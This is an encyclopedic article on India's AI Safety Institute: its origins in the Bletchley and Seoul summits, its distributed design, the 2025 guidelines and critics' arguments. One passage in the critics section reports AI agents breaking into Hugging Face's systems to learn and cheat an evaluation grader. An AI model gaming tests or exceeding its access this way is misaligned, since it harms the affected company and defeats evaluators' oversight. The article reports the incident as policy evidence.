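# The IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025

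## From the Bletchley summit to the January 2025 announcement

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is the Indian government's initiative for studying the risks of artificial intelligence and developing tools to reduce them. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced it in New Delhi on 30 January 2025. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year public programme for building up AI in India, and is designed to rely more on universities, companies and ministries than on a central laboratory. India joined a group of governments that had founded AI safety institutes since late 2023, though it reached the decision differently from most of them. There have since been questions about whether the institute exists as an organisation or is mainly a name for a set of research projects, and whether its creation marks a change in how India sees AI risk.

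### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a state-backed body that tests AI systems for risks and develops methods for doing so. The model is British. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the summit on AI safety that it hosted at Bletchley Park. (It has since renamed the body again, as the AI Security Institute.)

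The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives three reasons for creating the institute. AI companies tested their own models, but to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests, such as whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, require secret knowledge that only governments hold. And a government that understands the technology poorly will write poor rules for it. The institute therefore got three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The evaluations were to cover misuse (cyberattacks, biology, chemistry), harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the weaknesses of safeguards, and loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. The institute is not a regulator. It does not certify any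 system as safe and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

The United States announced its own institute at the same summit and placed it inside the federal standards agency (NIST, 2023). Japan followed in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) treat the British, American and Japanese institutes as one type: technical government bodies with a mandate for advanced AI and no regulatory powers. By October 2024 they counted seven jurisdictions with something comparable, the other four being the European Union, Canada, France and Singapore. Britain had set aside about £100 million for its institute until 2030, while the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

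Critics already thought the model was too narrow (it could neglect fairness, bias or national competitiveness), too likely to duplicate the work of standards bodies, and too close to the companies whose products the institutes tested. Araujo and colleagues suggested that a "second wave" of institutes might address innovation and the benefits of AI alongside safety, and that this could appeal to developing countries. Their example was India, where discussion focused mainly on AI's effects on health, education and agriculture. Their suggestion, published about three months before Vaishnaw's announcement, proved a good guess.

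### India at Bletchley and Seoul

India took part in the summits from the start. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT, attended the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists India among the participating countries. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time), whether through deliberate misuse or failures of control, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also welcomed "development-orientated approaches and policies" that would help poorer countries build up their own AI. India had therefore endorsed a strong warning about frontier models well over a year before it announced an institute, which counts against dating a change in its view to January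 2025.

In his plenary speech, quoted at length in ThePrint's agency report *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), Chandrasekhar called AI "the next big opportunity" and a "kinetic enabler" of India's digital economy, which was already growing faster than the rest of the economy. He claimed not to understand the phrase "AI for good", asking, "Is there an AI for bad?" But he also said that governments had let innovation "get ahead of regulation" on the internet, which had led to toxicity and misinformation. He wanted platforms and innovators to be accountable for harm to users, and he wanted a coalition of nations, not one or two countries, to shape the rules.

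On the second day, Chandrasekhar summarised India's position in remarks published by IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal. He said India must "use AI to transform people's lives" and ensure "safety, trust and accountability to ...". He put the purpose of AI first and treated safety as a condition for people to trust the technology enough to use it. He also joined sessions on the risks of frontier AI, but the harm he described in public was the familiar kind that platforms do to users.

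A smaller meeting at Bletchley on 2 November matters more for the history of the institutes. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met with the large AI companies to discuss testing. They agreed that external evaluators should examine frontier models before and after release, and that governments would invest in the capacity to do this. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list India among the participants.

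The same division appeared at the second summit, in Seoul, where the leaders' session on 21 May 2024 produced two texts. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the participants backed one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes. In its annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they declared their ambition to link such bodies in an international network. The participants were the same ten countries and the EU that took part in the Bletchley testing session, and India joined neither text.

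On 22 May ministers from 27 countries, including India, and an EU representative issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It describes risks more specifically than the Bletchley Declaration does. The ministers recognised that models could pose severe risks by helping non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance through deception or by replicating themselves without permission. They planned to share good practice and evaluation data "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", wording that a country without an institute could sign. They also asked for testing methods that account for cultural and linguistic diversity, which later became central to the design of India's institute.

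None of the summit documents records India refusing to join the leaders' texts, and the guest list may explain its absence better than reluctance does. *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Seoul hosts used the same invitation list as Bletchley and invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Signing the ministerial text was not automatic, since China is not among the signatories. India thus accepted the description of frontier risks twice but was not part of the group building institutions to test for them.

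### The IndiaAI Mission and the 2024 consultation

On 7 March 2024 India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem* describes seven components, or pillars. The compute pillar was to provide at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which AI models train and run. An innovation centre would develop Indian models, a datasets platform would make non-personal data available, and an applications initiative would work on problems put forward by ministries and states. FutureSkills would fund courses and laboratories outside the big cities, and a financing pillar would support start-ups. The seventh pillar, Safe and Trusted AI, was to fund responsible-AI projects, self-assessment checklists and governance frameworks. A written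 answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, put its allocation at 20.46 crore rupees, about 0.2% of the mission's budget.

Officials described the programme in the same terms Chandrasekhar had used abroad. Abhishek Singh, the senior civil servant who ran it, wrote of "social, economic, digital, and sustainable development for everybody" in the report on a summit that India hosted in July 2024. GPAI (2024), an intergovernmental partnership on AI, published the report. In December the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024) that India had taken the lead in making AI "available for all", and then mentioned a global framework for safety and trust in the same sentence.

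On 7 October 2024 Singh chaired a meeting at MeitY, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, to consult outsiders about the idea of an institute. Officials there described a body that would set standards, frameworks and guidelines without regulating or stifling innovation, according to OdishaBytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, which relays a *Hindustan Times* report with six unnamed sources. The ministry had sent questions in advance to a group that, according to OdishaBytes, included Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, industry associations such as Nasscom, several of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), consultancies and civil society groups.

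The Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), a reply dated 4 October, reproduces the ministry's questions. The ministry asked what the institute's core objectives should be and what structure would suit them. It also asked how the institute could develop "indigenous AI safety tools" that fit India's "unique challenges", who its strategic partners should be, how to win over stakeholders, and what part it should play in global discussions and standards. None of the questions mentions frontier models, dangerous capabilities or testing before release, which the British institute was set up to work on. Respondents could have raised these topics under "core objectives", but the ministry had already decided that the institute would develop Indian tools for Indian problems.

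The foundation, a New Delhi non-profit that works on digital access for marginalised communities, answered largely in that spirit. It asked for a focus on data quality, human values and ethics, and was more worried about bad decisions by systems with limited training data than about the safety of AI systems as such. It wanted civil society to hold at least a fifth of the places in the institute, and proposed that a safety committee with an outside member clear each AI tool before deployment. This requirement would have been close to licensing, which is hard to reconcile with the light body officials had in mind.

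By late October 2024, people who followed the process had a fairly clear idea of what the institute would look like. In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Sahiba (2024) of The Dialogue, a Delhi policy think tank, expected it to come under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. She recommended a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office coordinates work at partner institutions, and wanted the institute to advise policymakers as well as test systems and set standards.

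The government told Parliament less about the institute than it had told the October meeting. Derek O'Brien, a member of the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator, and whether the government had decided how to choose its members. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state, answered neither question in his reply of 20 December 2024, six weeks before the announcement, published in the Rajya Sabha's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). He began with "AI for All", cited a Stanford ranking that placed India in the top four countries, and described the seven pillars. He discussed the institute only in the last paragraph, where he said that the government had consulted industry, academia, civil society and international bodies on its "framework, scope, and operational model" so that it would serve as a "key pillar" of AI governance. He also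 reported that eight research projects had already been chosen under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar.

### 30 January 2025

Vaishnaw made the announcement at a press briefing in Electronics Niketan, the ministry's building in New Delhi, with Prasada and Singh beside him. The official summary, Digital India's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), lists four items in this order: more than 18,000 GPUs from private cloud providers, a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses), the safety institute, and AI applications that the mission would fund.

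The timing strongly influenced which of these announcements people would hear about. Ten days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones at a reported fraction of the cost, and on the Monday of that week technology shares had fallen sharply. Indian journalists wanted to know when India would match a Chinese firm that had done this with few chips. The Press Information Bureau's official release, *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), states that an Indian model is "likely to be ready within 6 months", but later puts the wait at eight to ten months. It lists 18,693 GPUs for the new facility, although its own breakdown by chip type adds up to 21,576. It compares this with 2,000 for DeepSeek and 25,000 for ChatGPT. The comparison overstates India's position, because it sets a pool of chips that ten suppliers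 would rent out to many users against the number that a single company needed to train a model. Researchers and start-ups would pay less than 100 rupees an hour for a GPU after a 40 per cent subsidy. Vaishnaw added that India could host DeepSeek's model on its own servers once it had passed security checks.

That offer has its own line among the release's four sub-headings, but the institute does not. The headline describes the coming Indian model as "safe & secure" as well as cheap. In the body, the Press Information Bureau first mentions the institute in one sentence, citing it as proof that safe deployment is a "top priority" and that India will take a "techno-legal approach", the government's term for governing AI through both technical tools and law. A fuller paragraph on the institute appears much later, after the list of successful GPU bidders.

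News reports gave the institute a similarly small share of their coverage, or less. The Press Trust of India's story, which ThePrint ran as *Global AI race*, opened with the foundation model and the GPUs, and reported that Vaishnaw "also said an AI safety institution will be started". IANS's *India likely to launch its own safe, affordable AI model* gave the institute one sentence, after the comparison with DeepSeek. The Week (2025) mentioned it near the end, and Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Empanels About 19,000 GPUs, Plans to Develop 6-8 LLMs* led with chips and language models.

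Some officials did publicize the institute on its own. The ministry posted about it separately on social media that day. The National e-Governance Division (NeGD) event note, *Media Interaction on IndiaAI’s safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), names the model in its title but describes only the institute. A day later the IndiaAI mission published an article about the institute, *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The plan still lacked detail. The mission would "incubate" the institute on the hub-and-spoke model, and partners would take up projects under the existing pillar, which had eight under way and was inviting more. The official release gave no director, budget, premises or opening date.

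## The government's case for a distributed institute

Officials have argued for the institute's distributed design in a short founding text in January 2025, national guidelines that November, and speeches and briefings during 2026. Their arguments are fairly consistent with each other, although events in 2026 have weakened some of them.

### The founding text of 31 January 2025

The institute's closest equivalent to a charter is the article that IndiaAI published the day after Vaishnaw's briefing. It describes the institute in four sentences, and most of the clauses specify part of its design.

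The IndiaAI Mission would "incubate" the institute. An "Independent Business Division" of the ministry runs the mission, so the institute would start as part of an existing programme and could begin work without an act of Parliament. Incubated organisations normally leave at some point, but the article does not explain when the institute would do so or what it would then become. Being inside the mission has a practical advantage because safety testing takes computing power and representative data, as Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the non-binding national framework that MeitY issued that November. By August 2025 the mission offered more than 38,000 GPUs at subsidised rates and 1,500 datasets, which few university groups could assemble for themselves.

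Universities, research bodies and private companies would join "the hub" and take up projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. In a strict hub-and-spoke model the partners are the spokes, so it is unclear whether the hub was to be an office with its own staff or just the partners acting together. The second call for projects, which the article advertises, was open to start-ups and companies as well as academic institutions. Its themes were watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection. There is good reason to include companies, because they have engineers and data that universities lack. But a company could receive public money to build a test that would later be used on its own products, and the article contains no rule on conflicts of interest.

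Under the most persuasive clause, the research was to use Indian datasets and suit India's "social, economic, cultural, and linguistic diversity". A bias test written by American researchers will probably cover race and gender but not caste. Ravindran and colleagues give another example. An AI model that reads radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus, and so help people carry out unlawful sex selection. A developer elsewhere might consider this harmless, and would have little reason to test for it.

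Like the official release, the article names no director, budget or start date. It gives the institute no legal powers or access to companies' models, and it does not mention frontier models. The institute could test models that were public or that developers volunteered, but it could not demand to see one before release. A defender of the plan could answer that funding research doesn't require legal powers and that a statute would have taken years, but this would not explain why no director was named.

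### What "techno-legal" means

The official release used the term "techno-legal", which does not appear in the founding text from the next day. The Newsmen's *India Set to Launch Its Own Safe and Affordable AI Model* reports that Vaishnaw announced an institute "adopting a techno-legal approach". Neither the release nor the news report explains the term.

Ravindran and colleagues later defined a techno-legal approach as one that "uses technology architectures to embed legal requirements directly into system design". The system itself then makes violations difficult, which leaves fewer for inspectors to catch afterwards. Their example is a data-sharing architecture from Indian finance, in which a firm can obtain a person's data only with a digital token that records consent. They consider extending it to AI training data, but concede that privacy techniques can reduce a model's performance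 and that the architecture is of little use after training.

In January 2026, the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, published a white paper on the techno-legal approach, as reported in IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*. Public TV quotes Sood as saying that the approach "embeds legal, technical, and institutional safeguards into AI systems by design". By October, "techno-legal" also described planned legislation. According to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026), the consultation paper would be the foundation of a "techno-legal regulatory framework".

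Deepfakes show how the two halves are supposed to work together. Suppose someone posts a fabricated video in which a well-known banker recommends a fraudulent investment. The program that generates the video can label it with a watermark, which a platform's software can read when the file is uploaded. If the file has no label, a detection tool can search it for traces of manipulation and estimate how likely it is to be fake. Neither tool gives anyone the power to make a platform remove the video or to punish the person who made it. The forger can also strip the watermark or use a program that never adds one, and detectors sometimes miss fake videos and flag real ones.

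The law complements the tools. Ravindran and colleagues note that the Information Technology Act and the criminal code already cover impersonation by deepfake. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's press office, adds that 2026 rules speed up the removal of synthetic content. But someone first has to establish that a video is fake and, preferably, who made it. Without tools this can take days, by which time many people have seen the video and some have sent money. The tools give platforms evidence quickly enough to meet a legal deadline and give the police something to trace.

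The combination still does not cover forgers who use their own software. Consent tokens work because everyone who wants the data has to go through the same system, but these forgers do not have to go through any. The guidelines accept that malicious actors can get around watermarks and that tracing content may threaten privacy, and they recommend techno-legal measures only as a "buttress" for law and policy. This also helps to explain why the institute lacks powers. It was to supply the technical measures, while the ministry, the regulators and the courts remained responsible for the legal ones.

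### Four premises and their weak points

The government's argument for this kind of institute comes down to four premises:

1. India mainly builds applications of AI, not frontier models.
2. Its likeliest harms are deepfakes, bias and failures in Indian languages.
3. The people who can study those harms are spread across many universities and other organisations.
4. A new regulator would slow down the adoption of AI, from which India expects most of its benefits.

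If all four premises hold, a small office that coordinates research and gives advice is a better choice than a central laboratory or a licensing authority. The premises about applications and likely harms justify the research agenda, the one about expertise justifies the spokes, and the one about adoption justifies the lack of regulatory powers. Any of these parts could therefore be wrong without the others being wrong.

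In September 2026, amid calls abroad for a pause in AI development, ministry sources said that India mainly deploys AI. According to Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026), they saw no reason for India to slow down, because the calls were largely about frontier models and much of India's work went into applications for its own people. Yet the IndiaAI Mission also pays for Indian foundation models. It backed the Chariot-1 models, whose November 2026 launch IANS reported in *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). PIB describes both a plan to "build the full AI stack" and a "deployment-first philosophy". The ministry can fairly reply that it never denied building models and said only that frontier models were not its main business.

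A harder objection to answer is that a country that deploys foreign models is exposed to their faults. Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, came close to making this objection. In Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), he cites Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI platform, as reasons for proper regulation and guardrails. The ministry sources Rediff cites had replied that companies must already report such incidents, and the government was tightening the reporting rules. Reporting helps after an incident but does not show in advance which models are likely to cause one.

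**The most likely harms are deepfakes, bias and language failures.** Vaishnaw called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" in The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Ravindran and colleagues want regulators to prioritise "real and present harm", and want India's risk assessment framework to use evidence of harm in India. This is a reasonable rule for a state with limited capacity, but the evidence was still missing. The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents to collect it, but scheduled the working version only for the medium term, so the ranking of harms is a plausible judgement rather than a measurement.

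Even a good database would count frequent harms better than rare, severe ones. The committee's list of risks includes loss of control and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. To address them, the committee proposes human oversight of critical decisions, automatic "circuit breakers" where a system acts too fast for people to follow, and regular exercises to anticipate new risks. These would help with systems that Indian organisations operate. But the committee's list of tasks for the institute does not mention frontier models, so nobody there has a specific duty to look for dangerous capabilities in them.

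**Expertise is spread out.** A central laboratory would have to recruit researchers away from their posts, whereas under the distributed plan, groups working on Tamil speech and medical images can stay with their data and students. Indian officials also treat capacity as the scarce resource abroad. In IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), Kirti Vardhan Singh, the junior foreign minister, argues that developing countries must close their "capacity gaps" before they can take a meaningful part in AI governance.

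Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, gave the strongest evidence against relying on scattered expertise. He said in October 2026 that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark", Business Standard reports. A benchmark is a shared set of test questions or tasks, and separate university projects will not produce one unless somebody chooses the tasks, maintains them and persuades developers to use them. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in Hindustan Times, warns that India will inherit other countries' definition of AI safety if it waits. The government's argument about local conditions is therefore also a reason to move faster than it has. The government can point to the 13 projects that Shrivastava said were already in place, with more to follow once the institute was formally constituted. The guidelines also recommend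 a "dedicated secretariat", which is a concession that the spokes need a real hub.

**A new regulator would slow adoption.** Ravindran and colleagues advise against mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary. They argue that existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime cover many AI harms, and that India does not need a separate AI law "at this stage". One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", but another is that adoption will stagnate without trust. Voluntary commitments that nobody can enforce may not build much trust. The committee recognised this and left room to make voluntary measures binding, and its long-term plan includes new laws for emerging risks.

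That point came sooner than "long-term" suggests. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, accepted that India might need dedicated legislation. He still held that regulation "shouldn't stifle innovation", but in *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (IANS, 2026) he also observed that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulation, now restricted access to some frontier models. *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that by October Vaishnaw believed the risks had crossed a "threshold" that demanded a law.

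The government can defend its consistency up to a point. A law need not create a new regulator, and the guidelines' advice was based on "the current assessment of risks", which changed. Industry opinion had also shifted, and the experts in Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) wanted a mixture of voluntary and binding measures. But the premise that light rules serve India best is now the weakest of the four, because the minister has qualified it. It is not yet known what he would replace them with. He had promised a consultation paper within a month of 8 October, but Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that it was late.

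### The institute's role in the November 2025 guidelines

MeitY formed the drafting committee in July 2025, under Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, to review more than 2,500 submissions on an earlier draft and write the final framework. Its members included Abhishek Singh, who had chaired the 2024 consultation on the institute, and the mission's then chief operating officer. The framework is therefore close to the ministry's own view.

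Ravindran and colleagues want the institute to be the "main body responsible for guiding the safe and trusted development" of AI in India. They say it should test AI systems for risks, draft standards and testing methods, and offer tools that check for bias or help explain a system's decisions. They also want it to train officials, forecast AI's effects on jobs, privacy and competition, and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. Elsewhere they suggest that it issue guidance on how existing laws apply to AI. This would be an unusual task for a research network and would require lawyers.

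This is a much larger job than the founding text describes, but it comes with no new powers. Sectoral regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India would keep enforcing the rules in their own fields. Companies would publish reports on their systems' risks and share sensitive ones in confidence with the relevant regulators. The committee also expects the institute to brief the government on how well industry is complying, so the institute would depend on regulators to pass those reports on. The committee recommends "adequate resources" without naming a sum, and says only that the institute "can" use the hub-and-spoke model.

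Official documents also differ on whether the institute already existed. In the foreword to the guidelines, Krishnan wrote that the mission "has instituted" it. Three months later, PIB listed it among the new institutions that the guidelines recommend establishing.

### The governance group and its expert committee

The drafting committee proposed a small AI Governance Group to decide policy, under the Principal Scientific Adviser and with the home and foreign ministries and several regulators among its members. In April 2026 the government created a somewhat different body, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), which MeitY's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* calls India's "central institutional mechanism" for AI governance policy. Vaishnaw chairs it and Prasada is his deputy. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)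 for unified national strategy* lists the scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, senior civil servants and a national security representative among the members. The list omits the home and foreign ministries and the regulators.

The group took over the tasks proposed in the guidelines, including studying emerging risks and gaps in the law, and was also given economic tasks. It is to plan the deployment of AI over the next decade, assess the effects on jobs in advance, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The sorting criteria are the availability of data, skills and legal frameworks, and the labour market's capacity to adjust. They do not include safety test results, although an institute's findings could contribute more to this decision than to any other.

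A Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) advises the group. According to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), the group sets the strategic direction, and the experts, who come from academia, industry and digital policy, turn technical questions into advice. Under the guidelines, the institute would give both bodies risk assessments and recommendations.

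If a university partner found that a medical chatbot gave dangerous advice in Bengali, the institute would check the result and inform the expert committee. The committee would brief the ministers' group, which could then ask the health authorities to act. This would give the institute influence without powers of its own. But the guidelines assign the study of "regulatory gaps" to all three bodies without settling whose view prevails, and the terms of reference for the ministers' group do not mention the institute or give it a seat.

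## What critics and foreign observers wanted

Hardly anyone who wrote about the institute opposed creating it. Critics complained that it would be unable to test the most powerful models, that it might adopt foreign priorities, or that a ministry promoting AI would control it. Several made more than one of these complaints.

### A body that can test models

Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of an American think tank, made an early case for an institute in the summer of 2024. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued that it would give expertise and institutional backing to the safety tools the IndiaAI Mission was already planning. They expected companies to support the idea, because good testing could reduce the pressure for burdensome regulation and help Indian products meet requirements in foreign markets. They also argued that an institute would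 keep India involved in international talks on AI safety. They said little about what dangerous models might do in India, and asked only for a "strategic dialogue", which the ministry's October consultation more or less provided.

On 1 October 2026, Hindustan Times published an opinion article urging India to get its own institute, twenty months after Vaishnaw had announced one. The summary under the headline defines such institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring them. A set of research grants does not meet that definition, which is presumably why the headline treats India as having no institute.

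Balaraman Ravindran is the most awkward critic for the government because he chaired the committee that wrote its guidelines. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026), Ravindran and Joshi call the guidelines thoughtful but say India still lacks experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". They also want rules on who may use which models, and mandatory incident reporting.

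Their evidence is the attack on Hugging Face. During an evaluation on nearly 900 security puzzles, roughly 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages. Within about five days, about 700 of them had together broken into the company's systems to learn how the automated grader worked so they could cheat it. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. The developer had switched off safeguards to measure what the model could do, and had no other monitoring that would have caught this. It took the developer about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to understand fully what had happened.

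This is strong evidence that developers cannot be the only people who check their models. It is weaker evidence for an Indian testing body, since the model was unreleased and running inside a foreign company, and an institute in Delhi could not have examined it without that company's permission. The institute could, however, test agents before an Indian bank or power company connects them to its systems, to find out whether they look for ways around their restrictions.

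Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of the company TalentiFi-X, would concentrate on that stage. He told Business Standard (*AI agents raise safety concerns*, 2026) that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". He would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains at frontier scale or a deployed system causes systemic harm, but would make rules binding for uses such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services. Although he shares the government's view that India mainly deploys AI, he considers independent testing the immediate priority.

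Some of the pressure comes from people concerned with national power. *India's AI Gambit* (2026), a report by the New Delhi think tank NatStrat, recommends expanding the official vision of "AI for All" to include sovereignty, science and security. On this view, testing foreign models is partly a way to learn what other countries' technology can do to India.

### An Indian or Southern agenda

Rudra Chaudhuri, a former director of Carnegie India, wanted something much less like the British institute than his colleagues' essay suggests. His paper *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes two camps among the Indian officials, companies and campaigners he spoke to. One thought an institute on India's terms would encourage other developing countries to follow and stop rich countries from setting global norms alone. The other suspected that India was considering an institute only because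 the West wanted it to, and companies feared another bureaucracy.

Chaudhuri found that much of this second group's scepticism came from seeing foreign institutes as rule-making bodies. This was largely a mistake, although Mohanty and Bharadwaj had pointed out that the European Union's AI Office, which serves as the EU's institute, does have legal powers. The fear of regulation helps to explain why Indian officials kept promising that their institute would not regulate.

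Chaudhuri proposed a physical centre, which did not have to be called an institute, at a leading technical university or an incubator and connected to existing groups of developers. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru would work there alongside Germans and Americans on agriculture, water or health. They would have cheap computing power and could adapt open models to data from India and similar countries. Regulation would stay with the ministries. The plan is attractive for a development laboratory, but it doesn't explain who would test the results or what would happen if a system failed. The institute announced four months later adopted the idea of connecting to existing groups but left out the foreign technologists.

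Sahiba's proposal was closer to the usual meaning of safety. She wanted a framework for testing applications in sectors such as health care, finance and logistics, with civil society organisations among the spokes. She also hoped India would run the first safety institute in the Global South and act as a bridge between rich and developing countries. But Kenya joined the international network of institutes at its start in November 2024, a month after she wrote.

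The debate about a national agenda revived after 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) carries a Press Trust of India report in which industry experts advised against copying the accord and called for a framework suited to India's languages, scale and emphasis on applications. According to Rediff, which ran the same report, they also thought a safety commitment should include government, universities, civil society and users as well as AI companies. Most of these groups have no role in the accord, which is between the US president and technology companies.

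Their list of risks is wider than the government's usual one. It includes deepfakes, fraud and privacy breaches, but also large-scale cyberattacks, election interference and attacks on critical infrastructure. So people can want an Indian framework without ignoring catastrophic risks.

A March 2025 article, summarised in *Designing India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) by the exam-coaching company Vision IAS, proposed that India develop evaluation metrics with other developing countries and also work with the network of institutes so that their results would be compatible. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) argues for legislation that could serve as an example to emerging economies. India's diplomats prefer a larger forum. According to IANS, Kirti Vardhan Singh told a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that the global dialogue on AI governance must take place at the United Nations.

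### Independence and binding duties

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital-rights group in New Delhi, objects more to the institute's place in government than to its research. In an analysis that The Wire published in November 2025 as *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, the IFF welcomed the institute and the two proposed governance bodies for adding to the state's capacity. But it argued that all three would be under the ministry's influence and would lack an independent statutory mandate, guaranteed resources or clear powers to halt or change harmful deployments. It also found no guaranteed places for civil society or the communities that AI systems affect.

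This was a little unfair to the drafting committee, which had not wanted the IT minister to head the governance group, but IFF turned out to be right when the minister became its chair in April 2026.

The institute would have a conflict of interest in testing Chariot-1, a family of Indian models backed by the IndiaAI Mission. If it found that Chariot-1 gave dangerous answers in Hindi, it would embarrass the Mission, which also incubates the institute. RegHorizon's *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) raised a similar worry about a technical secretariat that an earlier draft of the guidelines placed under the ministry. It warned that government or Big Tech projects might get preferential treatment, and suggested an oversight body with members from universities, industry and civil society.

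IFF is most concerned about AI that the state uses, for example in welfare and policing. It wants binding duties for high-risk systems and the strictest standards for public agencies. It notes that the guidelines require no public register of the algorithms that agencies use and create no explicit right to a human alternative for essential services.

*AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation, explains why existing law may not be enough. Indian law already prohibits various forms of discrimination, but if a recruitment tool marks down applicants from a disadvantaged caste, nobody has to tell them that software assessed them. Those who find out must gather the evidence themselves, and a court must then decide whether the employer or the developer is responsible. The two organisations argue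 that without disclosure duties and clear liability, the existing laws are "effectively meaningless in practice".

Some critics also find a contradiction in the techno-legal approach. It promises to prevent harm through system design, but the government's white paper limits regulatory mechanisms to giving guidance and deciding complaints after harm has occurred. They cite India's rural employment scheme, where mandatory checks against the Aadhaar biometric identity system excluded workers. Aadhaar is not an AI model, but the case is relevant because the rule was built into the technology, as the techno-legal approach recommends, and people lost work when the technology failed.

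Others want binding rules for different reasons. In *India's AI Reckoning* (2026), Jain and Tiwari call for a comprehensive AI law that would protect workers and make India more resilient to geopolitical pressure. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the company AiEnsured, told Business Standard that frontier and high-risk AI needs "an independent regulator with actual teeth", able to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. He is a testing specialist, so compulsory testing would probably benefit his business. He also wants the tests to cover Indian languages, accents, caste, religion and gender, which makes him one of the few to combine the main demands.

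### The British, American and Singaporean institutes

India's critics often cite foreign institutes as the alternative, but those institutes differ considerably. The British and American institutes have both changed their names, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table's funding and staff figures date from 2024, and its Indian entries describe the plan as announced.

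| Country | Host body | Regulatory powers | Money and staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | IndiaAI Mission, within MeitY | None | No budget, director or staff named | Public models, or those that developers volunteer |
| United Kingdom | Central government | None | About £100 million until 2030 | Voluntary; five models tested by mid-2024 |
| United States | NIST, the federal standards agency | None | $10 million and around a dozen staff | Voluntary |
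| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | None | An existing university centre | Co-led joint tests of models in 2025 |

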